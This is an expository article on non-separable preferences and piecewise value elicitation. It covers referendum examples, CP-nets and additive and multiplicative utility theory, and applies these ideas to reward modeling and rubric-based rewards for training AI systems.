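# Non-separable preferences and eliciting values piece by piece

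## Separable and non-separable preferences

A person has non-separable preferences when what they want in one respect depends on what they get in another. Someone who likes red wine with meat and white wine with fish has non-separable preferences about dinner. Decision theorists and students of voting have long studied such preferences, because many methods of finding out what people value involve asking about one thing at a time and then combining the answers. Ballots, many surveys and some methods companies use to train AI systems work this way. When preferences are non-separable, combining sincere answers can produce a result that nobody wants.

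*Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009) gives an example in which five voters must decide whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. The first voter most prefers the pool alone, then the court alone, then neither, then both. Whether this voter wants the pool therefore depends on whether the court will be built. Without a court, they prefer a pool to nothing, but with a court they would rather not add a pool, because having both is their last choice.

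This voter has a complete ranking of the possible outcomes, but whether they want the pool depends on whether the court is built. Three of the other voters are in the same position. One has the same ranking, and two prefer the court to the pool but also rank "both" last. Lang and Xia remark that these four will feel "ill at ease" when asked about one project. Only the fifth voter, who ranks "both" first and prefers either project alone to neither, can say yes to each project without risking regret.

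Lang and Xia don't explain why anyone would rank the options this way, but concern about cost would be enough to explain it. In *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011) built a mathematical model of voters who care about the total cost and showed that this concern alone produces non-separable preferences.

### Outcomes, features and baselines

An outcome is a complete option, such as "pool, no court". A feature is one way in which outcomes differ. The example has two features with two values each, so there are four outcomes. On a ballot the features are the issues, and in a scoring rubric they are the criteria.

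When people state a preference about a feature, they usually mean "all else equal" without saying it. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, quote the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table was better than a square table of much the same height, wood and price, not that any round table was better than any square one. In an all-else-equal question, a person compares two values of one feature while the other features stay fixed.

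The baseline is the set of values at which the other features are held fixed during the comparison. The choice of baseline decides the answer for the pool, but it may hardly matter for the table, since a person who prefers a round table in oak probably prefers a round one in pine too.

A questioner can state the baseline or leave the respondent to assume one. Lacy and Niou (2013), in *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, describe a 2004 survey of US citizens that did both. One question asked whether respondents wanted taxes to go up, stay level or go down, and by how much. Later questions asked the same thing but told respondents to suppose that the government had cut education spending by 25 percent, or had raised it by 25 percent. Someone answering the first question has to assume a level of education spending, perhaps the current one or the one they expect next year,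 and their answer doesn't show which.

Boutilier and colleagues give the formal condition for the baseline not to matter. Split the features into a group $X$ and the remainder $Y$. The group $X$ is preferentially independent of $Y$ if, for any two settings $x_1, x_2$ of the group and any two settings $y_1, y_2$ of the remainder,

$$x_1 y_1 \succeq x_2 y_1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad x_1 y_2 \succeq x_2 y_2,$$

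where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". In words, whichever setting of the group wins against one background wins against every background. A person's preferences are separable when this holds for every feature and every group of features. They are non-separable when it fails for at least one.

Preferences can pass the test for every single feature and still fail it for a group. A textbook chapter on referendums, *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, illustrates this with a dessert that may contain chocolate syrup, milk and ice cream. The eater always prefers having each ingredient to not having it, whatever else is in the bowl, so each ingredient passes the test alone. But the eater's ranking of combinations of syrup and milk depends on the ice cream. With ice cream, the second choice after having both is syrup alone, which makes a sundae. Without ice cream, the second choice is milk alone,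 because the eater prefers a glass of milk to a glass of syrup. The preferences are therefore non-separable, even though the preference about each single ingredient is stable. Lang and Xia, however, count preferences as separable if each single issue passes, a weaker property that other writers on referendums call "independence". The definitions coincide when there are only two features.

It can help to put numbers on outcomes. Suppose the first pool voter scores neither project at 0, the pool alone at 3, the court alone at 2 and both at −1. Adding the separate scores predicts 5 for both. The missing 6 points belong to the combination and to neither project by itself, and this part of an outcome's utility is the interaction. (Additive utility, a score with no such part, guarantees separability, though preferences can be separable without it.)

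Features interact in two main ways. They are complements when having one makes a person want the other more, and substitutes when having one makes them want the other less. Lacy and Niou call these "positive complements" and "negative complements". The pool and the court are substitutes, and so are the two bond issues in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?* by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker. In that example, a voter likes each bond issue but ranks passing both below passing neither, because they fear that passing both would lower the state's credit rating.

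For complements, the same authors imagine one proposition to lengthen prison sentences and another to build new prisons. A voter who thinks the jails are already overcrowded might most prefer that both pass, then neither, then only the new prisons, and lastly only the longer sentences. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018) describes a voter who will accept a higher property tax only if a proposal to improve the roads also passes. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) links a proposal for a city to sponsor a professional sports team with one to build a stadium.

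Some interactions don't fit either label well. Lacy and Niou point out that the direction is arbitrary for issues with no natural "more" and "less". Dependence can also run one way. Boutilier and colleagues describe a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine, but wants white wine with the fish soup and red with the vegetable. This diner can say which soup they prefer straight away, but has to know the soup before saying which wine they prefer.

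### Disagreement and ignorance are different problems

Non-separable preferences are easy to confuse with two other things that also make answers vary. One is disagreement between people. Two voters with perfectly separable preferences can still disagree about the pool, if one wants it and the other opposes it whatever else is decided. A good poll will measure this split correctly. Non-separability is an interaction within one person's ranking, so it would remain even if that person were the only voter.

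The two can look identical in the data, however. The first two voters in Lang and Xia's example have the same ranking. If the first expects the court to go ahead and the second expects it to fail, the first will answer no to the pool and the second yes. An analyst who saw only the answers would wrongly conclude that their preferences differ, and polling more people would not expose the mistake. The same ambiguity affects the human judgments used to train AI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that such data are not ground truth and that two reasonable annotators may disagree, but disagreement alone doesn't show whether they value different things or assumed different baselines.

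Non-separable preferences can also be confused with ignorance of the facts. Someone who can't say whether they want the pool because they don't know what it costs needs information about the pool, but Lang and Xia's first voter could know everything about the pool and still need to hear about the court. There is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) reports two survey experiments in which answers changed with the order of the questions. Non-separable preferences explained those changes, but respondents' level of political information did not.

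Still, the distinction isn't perfectly clear. The prison voter's preferences interact because the voter believes the jails are full. If the voter were persuaded that half the cells are empty, the link between the propositions might disappear. New facts can create or remove an interaction, but while it exists, a question about one proposition has no single answer.

### Four ways of asking piece by piece

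Piecewise elicitation means asking about features, issues, cases or criteria one at a time and combining the answers by a fixed rule. It takes four main forms:

- A verdict on each feature. A shopping service asks a customer whether they prefer this or that value of each attribute of a product, then looks for products that match the answers.
- A score on each criterion, which the evaluator then sums, usually with weights. Boutilier and colleagues note that engineers commonly assume this structure in design problems and ask users only for the weights.
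- A vote on each issue. In a referendum with several propositions, each voter marks yes or no on every one, and each passes or fails on its own majority.
- A choice in each single case. A researcher who wants a rule for allocating kidneys, say, shows a person one pair of patients after another and asks who should get the organ.

Choices in single cases also belong on the list, although this is less obvious because the person sees everything about the case in front of them. Flanigan and Si (2026) explain why in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. The researcher wants to learn a whole decision rule, which fixes what to do in every case, so the rule is the outcome and each case is one feature of it. Their running example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will hit one of two groups and the rule determines which group is spared. Suppose a person wants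 a rule that doesn't disproportionately harm protected groups. Which group they want spared in one accident then depends on who is spared in the others, and a question about one accident doesn't include that information.

### How AI systems learn from human judgments

AI developers use both whole judgments and piecewise ones. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between its responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

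The preferences mostly come from comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Lambert's reason for using comparisons is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen response only has to be better than the other, so it may still be incorrect.

To turn choices into scores, developers normally use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ at

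$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The probability that people choose one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores. With equal scores, each response has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88 percent. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Developers train it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, which means raising the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The trained model can then score responses that no person has read.

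Nothing in this procedure requires the features of a response to be separable. Think of confidence and correctness. A confident tone improves a right answer and makes a wrong one worse, so a judge who sees the whole response can reward confidence in one and punish it in the other. The Bradley-Terry formula needs a single score for each response and is silent about how that score depends on the response's features. A reward model can in principle learn the interaction, provided that the comparisons contain enough examples of it and the judges notice. (They don't always: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions labelers who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.)

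A developer who compares whole responses avoids assuming that preferences are separable across the parts of a response, but still assumes they are separable across prompts, because the reward model scores a response to one prompt without regard to what the system does on others. Flanigan and Si prove that models of the Bradley-Terry type correspond to a special case of their framework in which a person's priorities are separable across cases.

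A rubric, by contrast, is a list of criteria, usually weighted, written for a particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt that asks the model to act as a museum curator and suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its criteria include naming exactly five artifacts, taking each from a different culture and period, and avoiding unnecessary detail. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, each meant to be assessable "in isolation". In one version of their method, another language model marks each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contrasts this kind of weighted sum with a learned score for the whole response. In a weighted sum, a mark for one criterion adds the same amount whatever the other marks are. A response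 can therefore make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) observes.

### Why anyone asks piecewise

The simplest reason to ask about issues one at a time is that the number of combinations multiplies with each added issue. Lang and Xia imagine a group choosing a common menu of a first course, a main course, a dessert and a wine, with six options for each. The group has 24 items to consider if it chooses the courses one by one, but 1,296 menus if it chooses them together. The 1990 California ballot that Brams and colleagues studied had 28 propositions, which allow more than 268 million combinations of yes and no, too many for any voter to rank. Asking only for each voter's favorite combination is feasible, but Lang and Xia warn that with many issues and few voters, every combination might get at most one vote.

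Whole outcomes are also hard to judge well. Lambert lists biases in comparisons of complete responses, such as favoring longer answers or giving too much weight to how an answer begins. Scoring each criterion separately draws attention to things a hurried reader would miss and records why a response scored as it did.

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether criteria help a judge. They took medical answers that practitioners had approved, made altered versions of them, and had language models of various sizes score both versions out of ten. Judges of every size preferred the approved answer more often when they had a rubric for the question, and the smallest judges improved most. But each judge gave one overall mark with all the criteria in view, rather than separate marks to be added up. The experiment is therefore good evidence for telling a judge what to look for, but it doesn't support treating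 the value of each criterion as independent of the others.

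## What questions about one feature at a time can recover

In the first pool voter's scores, the interaction between the pool and the court was −6. Each added feature creates more combinations, and each combination can have its own interaction. Questions about one feature at a time miss most of these interactions, though in some cases that does no harm.

### Utility as a sum over combinations

Take outcomes with $n$ yes/no features, and give the outcome with no features present a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome $x$ is then

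$$u(x) = \sum_{S} m(S),$$

where the sum runs over every non-empty group $S$ of features that are all present in $x$. For a single feature, $m$ is the utility of having that feature and nothing else. For a pair, it is what remains after subtracting the two single terms:

$$m(\{i,j\}) = u(\{i,j\}) - u(\{i\}) - u(\{j\}).$$

The term for a group of three features is what remains of the group's value after subtracting the terms for the single features and pairs inside it, and larger groups follow the same rule. The expansion requires no assumptions about the person, because each outcome has one term that no smaller outcome contains, and this term accounts for whatever the others leave unexplained. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* that such a sum can represent any ranking of outcomes but needs $2^n - 1$ separate numbers.

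In one example, four features are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and having the first three together subtracts 10. Every pair is worth exactly the sum of its parts. The first three together are worth 1 + 2 + 3 − 10 = −4, which is worse than having nothing. An analyst who had asked about every feature and every pair would have predicted 6.

Now suppose the analyst asks about one feature at a time, each against the baseline where nothing is present. If the person can answer "How much better is the pool than nothing?" with a number, that number is exactly the single term for the pool. A yes or no gives only the term's sign. With $n$ questions the analyst learns $n$ of the $2^n - 1$ terms and nothing about the others. For 20 features, that means learning 20 single terms out of 1,048,575 terms, which also include 190 for pairs and 1,140 for groups of three.

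A different baseline doesn't solve the problem. If features 2 and 3 are already present, the gain from adding feature 1 is

$$m(\{1\}) + m(\{1,2\}) + m(\{1,3\}) + m(\{1,2,3\}).$$

The answer to this question contains information about interactions, but it combines four terms into one number, and the analyst can't separate them without asking more questions.

With few features, it is practical to ask about every combination. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a study in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it was to land with various cloud ceilings, visibilities and amounts of fuel. They built each pilot's utility function from three one-feature curves and eight constants, enough to cover every interaction. They then showed each pilot 40 pairs of complete situations and compared the pilot's choices with the function's predictions. Keeney reports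 that they found the results satisfactory. With 20 features, the same approach would need over a million constants, so analysts leave most of them out. Keeping only those for single features and pairs leaves 210, and generalized additive models keep terms for a chosen set of feature groups.

### One resident, four baselines

Consider another resident of the town with the pool and the court, who is less worried about cost than the first voter. This resident scores neither project at 0, the pool alone at 4, the court alone at 3 and both at 2. Writing the pool first and the court second,

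$$u(00)=0,\quad u(10)=4,\quad u(01)=3,\quad u(11)=2.$$

The single terms are 4 and 3, and the interaction is 2 − 4 − 3 = −5. The best outcome is the pool alone.

Suppose the town asks about each project separately and builds whatever gets a yes. If the resident assumes that nothing else will be built, they compare the pool with nothing (4 against 0) and the court with nothing (3 against 0), and say yes each time. The town builds both, which is the resident's third choice. If the resident assumes instead that the other project is certain, they compare both projects with the court alone (2 against 3) and say no to the pool, then compare both with the pool alone (2 against 4) and say no to the court. The town builds nothing, which is the resident's worst outcome.

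| Baseline | Pool? | Court? | Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (neither) | yes | yes | 11 | 2 |
| 10 (pool only) | yes | no | 10 | 4 |
| 01 (court only) | no | yes | 01 | 3 |
| 11 (both) | no | no | 00 | 0 |
| Average over baselines | yes (+1.5) | yes (+0.5) | 11 | 2 |

All the answers are sincere, but each of the four baselines leads to a different outcome. The only baseline that leads to the best outcome is the best outcome itself, so an analyst would need to know the best outcome already to choose that baseline reliably.

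Instead of choosing a baseline, the town could average each project's effect over all backgrounds. Conjoint surveys, which vary many features at random, commonly report such averages. The pool adds 4 points without the court and takes away 1 point with it, so its average effect is +1.5. The court adds 3 points without the pool and takes away 2 with it, so its average effect is +0.5. Both averages are positive, so the town again builds both. The averages are correct, but they describe each project's effect across all backgrounds, and the town has to choose one background.

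A cleverer way of combining the answers wouldn't help either. A neighbor might have the same scores as the resident, except that having both projects is worth 8. Both would give the same answers when asked about each project from the baseline of neither, even if the town asked for numbers. But the neighbor's best outcome is both projects and the resident's is the pool alone, so any fixed rule for turning these answers into a decision will miss the best outcome for at least one of them.

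### What separability buys

When preferences are separable, a question about one feature has the same answer at every baseline, so one question per feature is enough to find the best outcome. Any other outcome can be turned into the one where every feature has its preferred value by changing at most $n$ features, one at a time. Each change is an improvement whatever the other features are, so that outcome is better than all the others. For 20 yes/no features, 20 answers identify the best of 1,048,576 outcomes.

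The argument requires each single feature to pass the test, but not groups of features, so it covers even the dessert eater, whose preferences fail it only for groups of ingredients. It also requires every combination to be possible. If the pool and a new library both require the same plot of land, a resident who says yes to each hasn't told the town which to build.

Budgets cause the same trouble in a less obvious way. Gilbert and colleagues give two additive utilities for four features, one with values 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the other with values 1, 3, 4 and 5. Someone with either utility wants all four features and ranks them in the same order of importance. But the first and fourth features together are worth more than the second and third together under the first utility (6 against 5), and less under the second (6 against 7).

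Suppose the features are projects costing 1, 2, 3 and 4 million dollars, and the town has 5 million to spend. Under either utility, the best set it can afford is either the first and fourth projects or the second and third. Which pair is better depends on which utility the residents have, and neither yes/no answers nor a ranking of the projects can determine that. Even though the projects don't interact, the town needs information about trade-offs, which it can get only by asking about more than one project at once. Gilbert and colleagues designed their method to make a prediction only when all the simplest models that fit a person's stated preferences agree on it.

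### From separable to additive

With an additive utility, an analyst can compare the sets a budget allows by adding up the scores in each one. Additive utility always gives separable preferences, because the scores for any features two outcomes share cancel out of the comparison. The converse is harder, and the standard result comes from the economist Gérard Debreu. As Smith and Dyer (2021) state it in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, an additive utility over three or more features exists if and only if every group of features is preferentially independent of the rest.

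Debreu's theorem applies to features that vary continuously, such as salary or commuting time, and to preferences that don't jump when an outcome changes very slightly. *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) states that at least three features must be essential, meaning that each makes a difference to the person in at least some circumstances. The resulting utility is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) gives a version for bundles of features. If at least three bundles matter and every union of bundles is separable from the rest, the utility is a sum of one score per bundle, and features inside a bundle may interact freely.

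With only two features, separability is too weak to guarantee an additive form. A worker who always wants more pay and more holiday has separable preferences over the two, however they trade one for the other. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) notes that with two features an additive form needs a further assumption, the hexagon condition. Suppose one step up in pay is exactly as good to the worker as one step up in holiday, and that two steps of pay, two steps of holiday and one step of each are all equally good. The hexagon condition requires that two steps of pay with one of holiday be exactly as good as one step of pay with two of holiday. With three or more features, the condition follows from separability.

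With 20 features, there are too many groups to check them all. But the economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that an analyst can check far fewer if the features are continuous and every feature always matters. Under those conditions, if two overlapping groups are each separable, so are their union, their overlap and the parts outside the overlap. The analyst can therefore check features 1 and 2 as a pair, then 2 and 3, and so on, which takes 19 checks for 20 features.

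The shortcut can fail for yes/no features. Imagine someone who badly wants a holiday at the coast and wants to pack a towel and a snorkel only if they are going. Whether or not they pack the snorkel, they rank coast with towel first, then coast without towel, then neither, then towel without coast. The pair of coast and towel is therefore separable, and so is the pair of coast and snorkel. But the towel alone isn't separable, because they want it only if they are going to the coast. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* proves that the overlap of two separable groups of yes/no features is always separable, but the rest of Gorman's result can fail for such features.

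### Separable orders with no additive score

Debreu's theorem doesn't apply to yes/no features either, since they don't vary continuously. The question of whether every separable ranking of yes/no outcomes has an additive score first came up in probability. According to Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, Bruno de Finetti asked in 1951 whether every consistent ranking of events by likelihood can be matched by numerical probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that some can't. The mathematics is the same if one replaces events with sets of features and "more likely" with "better". Every strict separable ranking has an additive score when there are up to four yes/no features, but some rankings with five features don't have one.

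Maclagan gives a complete ranking of the 32 outcomes for five features, which can be called $a$ to $e$. The ranking is separable, and it includes these four preferences, where $\prec$ means "is worse than":

$$d \prec ab, \qquad bc \prec ad, \qquad ae \prec bd, \qquad abd \prec ce.$$

Suppose each feature had a score, and add up the scores on the four left-hand sides and on the four right-hand sides. Both totals contain $a$, $b$ and $d$ twice and $c$ and $e$ once, so they must be equal. But if each left-hand side scored less than its right-hand side, the left total would be smaller, so no set of scores can satisfy all four comparisons.

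Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved that contradictions of this sort are the only obstacle to an additive score. Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011), in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*, restate the theorem to say that a strict separable ranking has an additive score exactly when there is no list of its preferences in which the features on the worse sides can be rearranged into those on the better sides. Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011), in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, explain that two or three preferences are never enough to produce a contradiction. Maclagan's list of four is therefore as short as possible.

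This failure is mild for practical elicitation. Maclagan shows that reversing $d \prec ab$, along with the same comparison when $c$, $e$ or both are added to each side, produces a ranking that does have an additive score, with weights of 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22. An analyst who used those weights for the person with the original ranking would get 4 of the 496 possible comparisons wrong. Additive scores can get far more comparisons wrong when preferences aren't separable at all.

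### Interactions that never reverse a preference

An interaction in someone's utility doesn't have to make their preferences non-separable. If having two features together is worth more than the sum of their separate values, but each is always worth having, then the answers to yes/no questions stay the same from every baseline. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made much use of a utility function of this type. For $n$ features it is

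$$1 + k\,u(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + k\,k_i\,u_i(x_i)\bigr).$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of feature $i$, from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best. The constant $k_i$ is the utility of an outcome with feature $i$ at its best and everything else at its worst, on a scale where the best possible outcome has utility 1. If the constants $k_i$ add up to 1, the utility is additive. If they add up to less than 1, $k$ is positive and the features are complements. If they add up to more than 1, $k$ is between −1 and 0 and the features are substitutes.

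For example, suppose there are two features, with constants 0.4 and 0.3. The score is 0 when both features are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best, so the interaction must contribute the remaining 0.3. The formula gives $k = 2.5$, which makes the interaction term $k\,k_1 k_2 = 2.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.3$.

A multiplicative utility requires only $n$ one-feature scores and $n$ constants, the same as an additive one, and the formula then determines every interaction. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) gives conditions under which a utility must be either additive or multiplicative. An analyst can check these conditions by asking about trade-offs between two features or gambles on one. One condition is that a person's choices among gambles on a feature don't depend on the other features. Keeney used the two-feature version with the nurse who ordered blood for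 Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The features were how often the hospital ran short and how much blood went out of date. The nurse had no formal scientific training, and Keeney thought the procedure went very smoothly.

Because a single number $k$ governs every interaction, the form can't describe someone for whom a pool and a court are substitutes while a sports team and a stadium are complements. It also can't describe the resident in the table above, since under this formula improving one feature always improves the overall outcome. And although each constant $k_i$ concerns one feature, the analyst can't find it by asking about that feature alone. A usual method is to have the person compare complete outcomes, by asking what chance of getting the best possible outcome, with the worst possible outcome as the alternative, would be as good as having feature $i$ at its best for certain.

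Smith and Dyer show how easily an analyst can go wrong by omitting the other features. In their example, a person values a life by its quality $q$, its length in years $l$ and a factor for consumption. With consumption held constant, the value is proportional to $q\sqrt{l}$. These preferences are separable, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive utility exists.

An analyst then asks which quality of life is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1. The natural answer is 0.6, because value is proportional to quality when length is fixed. But in the additive utility, the halfway point is the quality at which the person would give up as many years to rise from 0.2 to that quality as to rise from that quality to 1. If each step starts from 50 years, that quality is about 0.447, and the person would give up 40 years for each step. An analyst who records 0.6 and does the same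 for length ends up with the wrong formula, which adds a score for $q$ to a score for $\sqrt{l}$.

The error can change a decision. Two years in perfect health have a true value of $1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and 18 years at a quality of 0.4 have one of $0.4 \times \sqrt{18} \approx 1.70$, so the person prefers the longer life. With each feature rescaled from 0 to 1 (over lengths of 0 to 50 years) and given equal weight, the mistaken additive formula gives the short life a higher score than the long one, 0.6 compared with 0.425.

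Smith and Dyer argue that almost nobody asks the correct two-feature question, because it is very hard to answer. Analysts usually score each feature separately and add the results, which assumes that an improvement in one feature is worth the same amount whatever the others are. That is a stronger assumption than separability. The applications they discuss include a US Air Force model with 134 features, for which project teams agreed on the shape of each feature's curve before assessing points on it.

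### Counting separable preferences

Few of the possible strict rankings of outcomes are separable. Two yes/no features give 4 outcomes and 24 rankings, of which 8 are separable. The 8 come from four ways to choose the preferred value of each feature and two ways to choose which feature matters more. Three features give 40,320 rankings, of which 96, or about 0.24 percent, are separable. The 96 come from eight ways to choose the preferred values, six orders of importance, and two possibilities for whether the most important feature outweighs the other two combined.

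The share of rankings that are separable falls sharply with a fourth feature. *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 14 patterns for four features, up from two for three. That makes 5,376 separable rankings out of about 20.9 trillion, or one in 3.9 billion. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* cites a stronger result by Hodge and TerHaar. As the number of features grows, the probability that a random ranking has no separable group of features, apart from the trivial group of all of them, approaches 1.

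These figures treat every ranking as equally likely, but real preferences usually have reasons behind them, so the figures don't show that nearly everyone has non-separable preferences. Someone who wants lower taxes and better roads for unrelated reasons may well have separable preferences over the two, even though such rankings are a small share of all possible ones. Allen et al. (2016) acknowledge in *Generating CP-nets Uniformly at Random* that random models of preference have drawbacks, and present them as a first step where data are hard to gather.

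The same reasoning would also imply that hardly anyone worries about what a ballot will cost them, which is implausible. Golenbiewski and colleagues found that rankings consistent with their model of cost-conscious voters are rare in randomly generated electorates, but that doesn't show that such preferences are rare in people.

The count also does not distinguish serious failures from harmless ones. Brams and colleagues found that 384 of the 40,320 rankings for three issues pass the test for each single issue. Of these, 96 are fully separable, and the strict definition counts the other 288 as non-separable. For all 384, asking one question per issue still finds the best outcome whenever every combination is possible.

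## CP-nets: asking for conditional preferences

The diner who has to know the soup before choosing a wine can still say which wine they want with each soup. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a way to collect and combine such answers. The analyst still asks about one feature at a time, but each question states the values of the other features that affect the answer and can omit the rest.

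### Eliciting a dinner

Boutilier and colleagues describe the elicitation in two steps. For each feature, the analyst first asks which other features can change the person's preference about it. These are the feature's parents. Then, for every combination of the parents' values, the analyst asks which value of the feature the person prefers, all else equal. In the graph, an arrow runs from each parent to the feature, and each feature has a table of the answers.

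One of their examples adds a main course to the diner's choice of soup and wine. The diner prefers meat to fish, but doesn't want two fish courses in one dinner. The graph is a chain, main course → soup → wine, with these tables:

| Feature | Parent | Preferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | meat |
| Soup | main course | with meat: fish soup; with fish: vegetable soup |
| Wine | soup | with fish soup: white; with vegetable soup: red |

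Each of the diner's five answers covers several pairs of dinners. For example, "meat" in the top row means that the diner prefers meat to fish whichever soup and wine come with it. Together, the answers determine which dinner the diner prefers in each of the 12 pairs that differ in a single feature.

To find the best dinner, the analyst starts at the root of the graph, the feature with no parents, and follows the arrows. The diner prefers meat. With meat they prefer fish soup, and with fish soup they prefer white wine. No other dinner can be better, because changing each feature of any dinner to its preferred value, in the same order, never makes the dinner worse and always leads to meat, fish soup and white wine. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the analyst sets the main course to fish and continues from there, which gives vegetable soup and red wine.

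The tables can also rank dinners that differ in more than one feature. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the diner prefers meat, vegetable soup and red wine to fish, fish soup and white wine. Starting from the second dinner, the analyst can make three changes:

1. Replace the fish soup with vegetable soup, which the diner prefers when the main course is fish.
2. Replace the white wine with red, which they prefer with vegetable soup.
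3. Replace the fish with meat, which they always prefer.

Each change is an improvement, so the diner must prefer the last dinner in the chain to the first. The order of the changes matters, because replacing the fish with meat at the start would produce the best dinner, and no improvement could lead from there to vegetable soup. Boutilier and colleagues proved that when the graph has no cycles, the tables imply a preference between two outcomes exactly when a chain of such improvements connects them.

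### The cost of tables and comparisons

A yes/no feature with $k$ yes/no parents needs a table with $2^k$ rows, so each extra parent doubles the number of questions about that feature. With 20 features, the tables have at most 75 rows in total if each feature has at most two parents, but 1,048,575 if every feature depends on all the features before it.

Clever questioning can't avoid this growth. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) calculates the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of CP-nets without cycles, the largest number of comparisons whose answers can come out in every possible pattern. For comparisons between outcomes that differ in only one of $n$ yes/no features, it is $2^n - 1$. By a general theorem, any method of identifying the right CP-net must sometimes ask at least 0.415 times that many questions, or about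 435,000 for 20 features. CP-nets therefore save effort only for people whose preferences on each feature depend on few other features.

Features with many values also make tables long. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (Yaman and desJardins, 2012) describes an online trader who wants payment by check for cheap items and by credit card for expensive ones. If the price can take 1,000 values, the payment table has 1,000 rows, although the trader's preference changes only once, at $50. Yaman and desJardins's version of CP-nets groups the prices on each side of $50 in the payment table. It still records that the trader wants a high price when selling and a low one when buying.

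Once the tables are complete, the time needed to find the best outcome grows only in proportion to the number of features, provided that the graph has no cycles. Boutilier and colleagues describe software that uses this method to display medical records. A physician specifies how each item should appear given how other items appear, for example that an X-ray should appear in plain form when part of a CT scan is on screen. When a reader opens part of the scan, the software keeps that choice fixed and works down the graph to rearrange the other items.

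Comparing two given outcomes is much harder, because a program has to search for a chain of improvements and may run into dead ends. For yes/no features, the difficulty depends on the shape of the graph:

- If each feature has at most one parent and there are no cycles, the graph is a tree or a set of trees. Boutilier and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of features.
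- If features can have several parents, but no loop appears even when one ignores the direction of the arrows, the time is still polynomial in the size of the CP-net, as long as the number of parents stays below some fixed limit.
- If loops can appear in that sense, but at most one directed path connects any two features, the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm for such problems that is fast in every case.
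- If the graph can contain cycles, the problem is PSPACE-complete, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, proved this, and showed that checking whether the tables contradict each other is just as hard.

These results matter, for example, when a town can't afford the best outcome and has to compare the others. A shop has an easier task if it only wants to list its products in an order that doesn't contradict the customer's answers. Boutilier and colleagues show that a program can produce such an order quickly if the network has no cycles.

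### Learning a CP-net from answers

The two-step interview assumes that people know which features their preferences depend on. In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) consider the case where people can't say. In their example, a robot chooses evening outfits for its owner, Susan. An outfit has six features, but she cares about only three. She prefers a black jacket and black pants to white ones, and she wants a red shirt if the jacket and pants are the same color and a white shirt if they aren't.

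The robot learns when Susan changes one item of the outfit it has chosen, because the change reveals a mistake in its current CP-net. It can also ask her to compare two outfits that differ in one item. Suppose she wants the red shirt with one set of clothes and the white shirt with another. At least one of the items that differ between the sets must be a parent of the shirt. The robot swaps about half of those items, asks about the shirt again, and learns from her answer which half contains a parent. It repeats this until it has narrowed the search to a single item.

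Koriche and Zanuttini's method identifies any CP-net without cycles by proposing candidate CP-nets, each of which the person accepts or refutes with a counterexample, and by asking comparison questions. They proved that it needs at most size + 1 candidates and $e\lceil \log_2 n\rceil$ comparisons, where size is the number of table rows plus the number of arrows, $e$ is the number of arrows, and $n$ is the number of features. Susan's CP-net has six rows and two arrows, so the robot needs at most nine candidates and six comparisons. If her outfits had 1,000 features and she still cared about the same three, the limits would be nine candidates and 20 comparisons.

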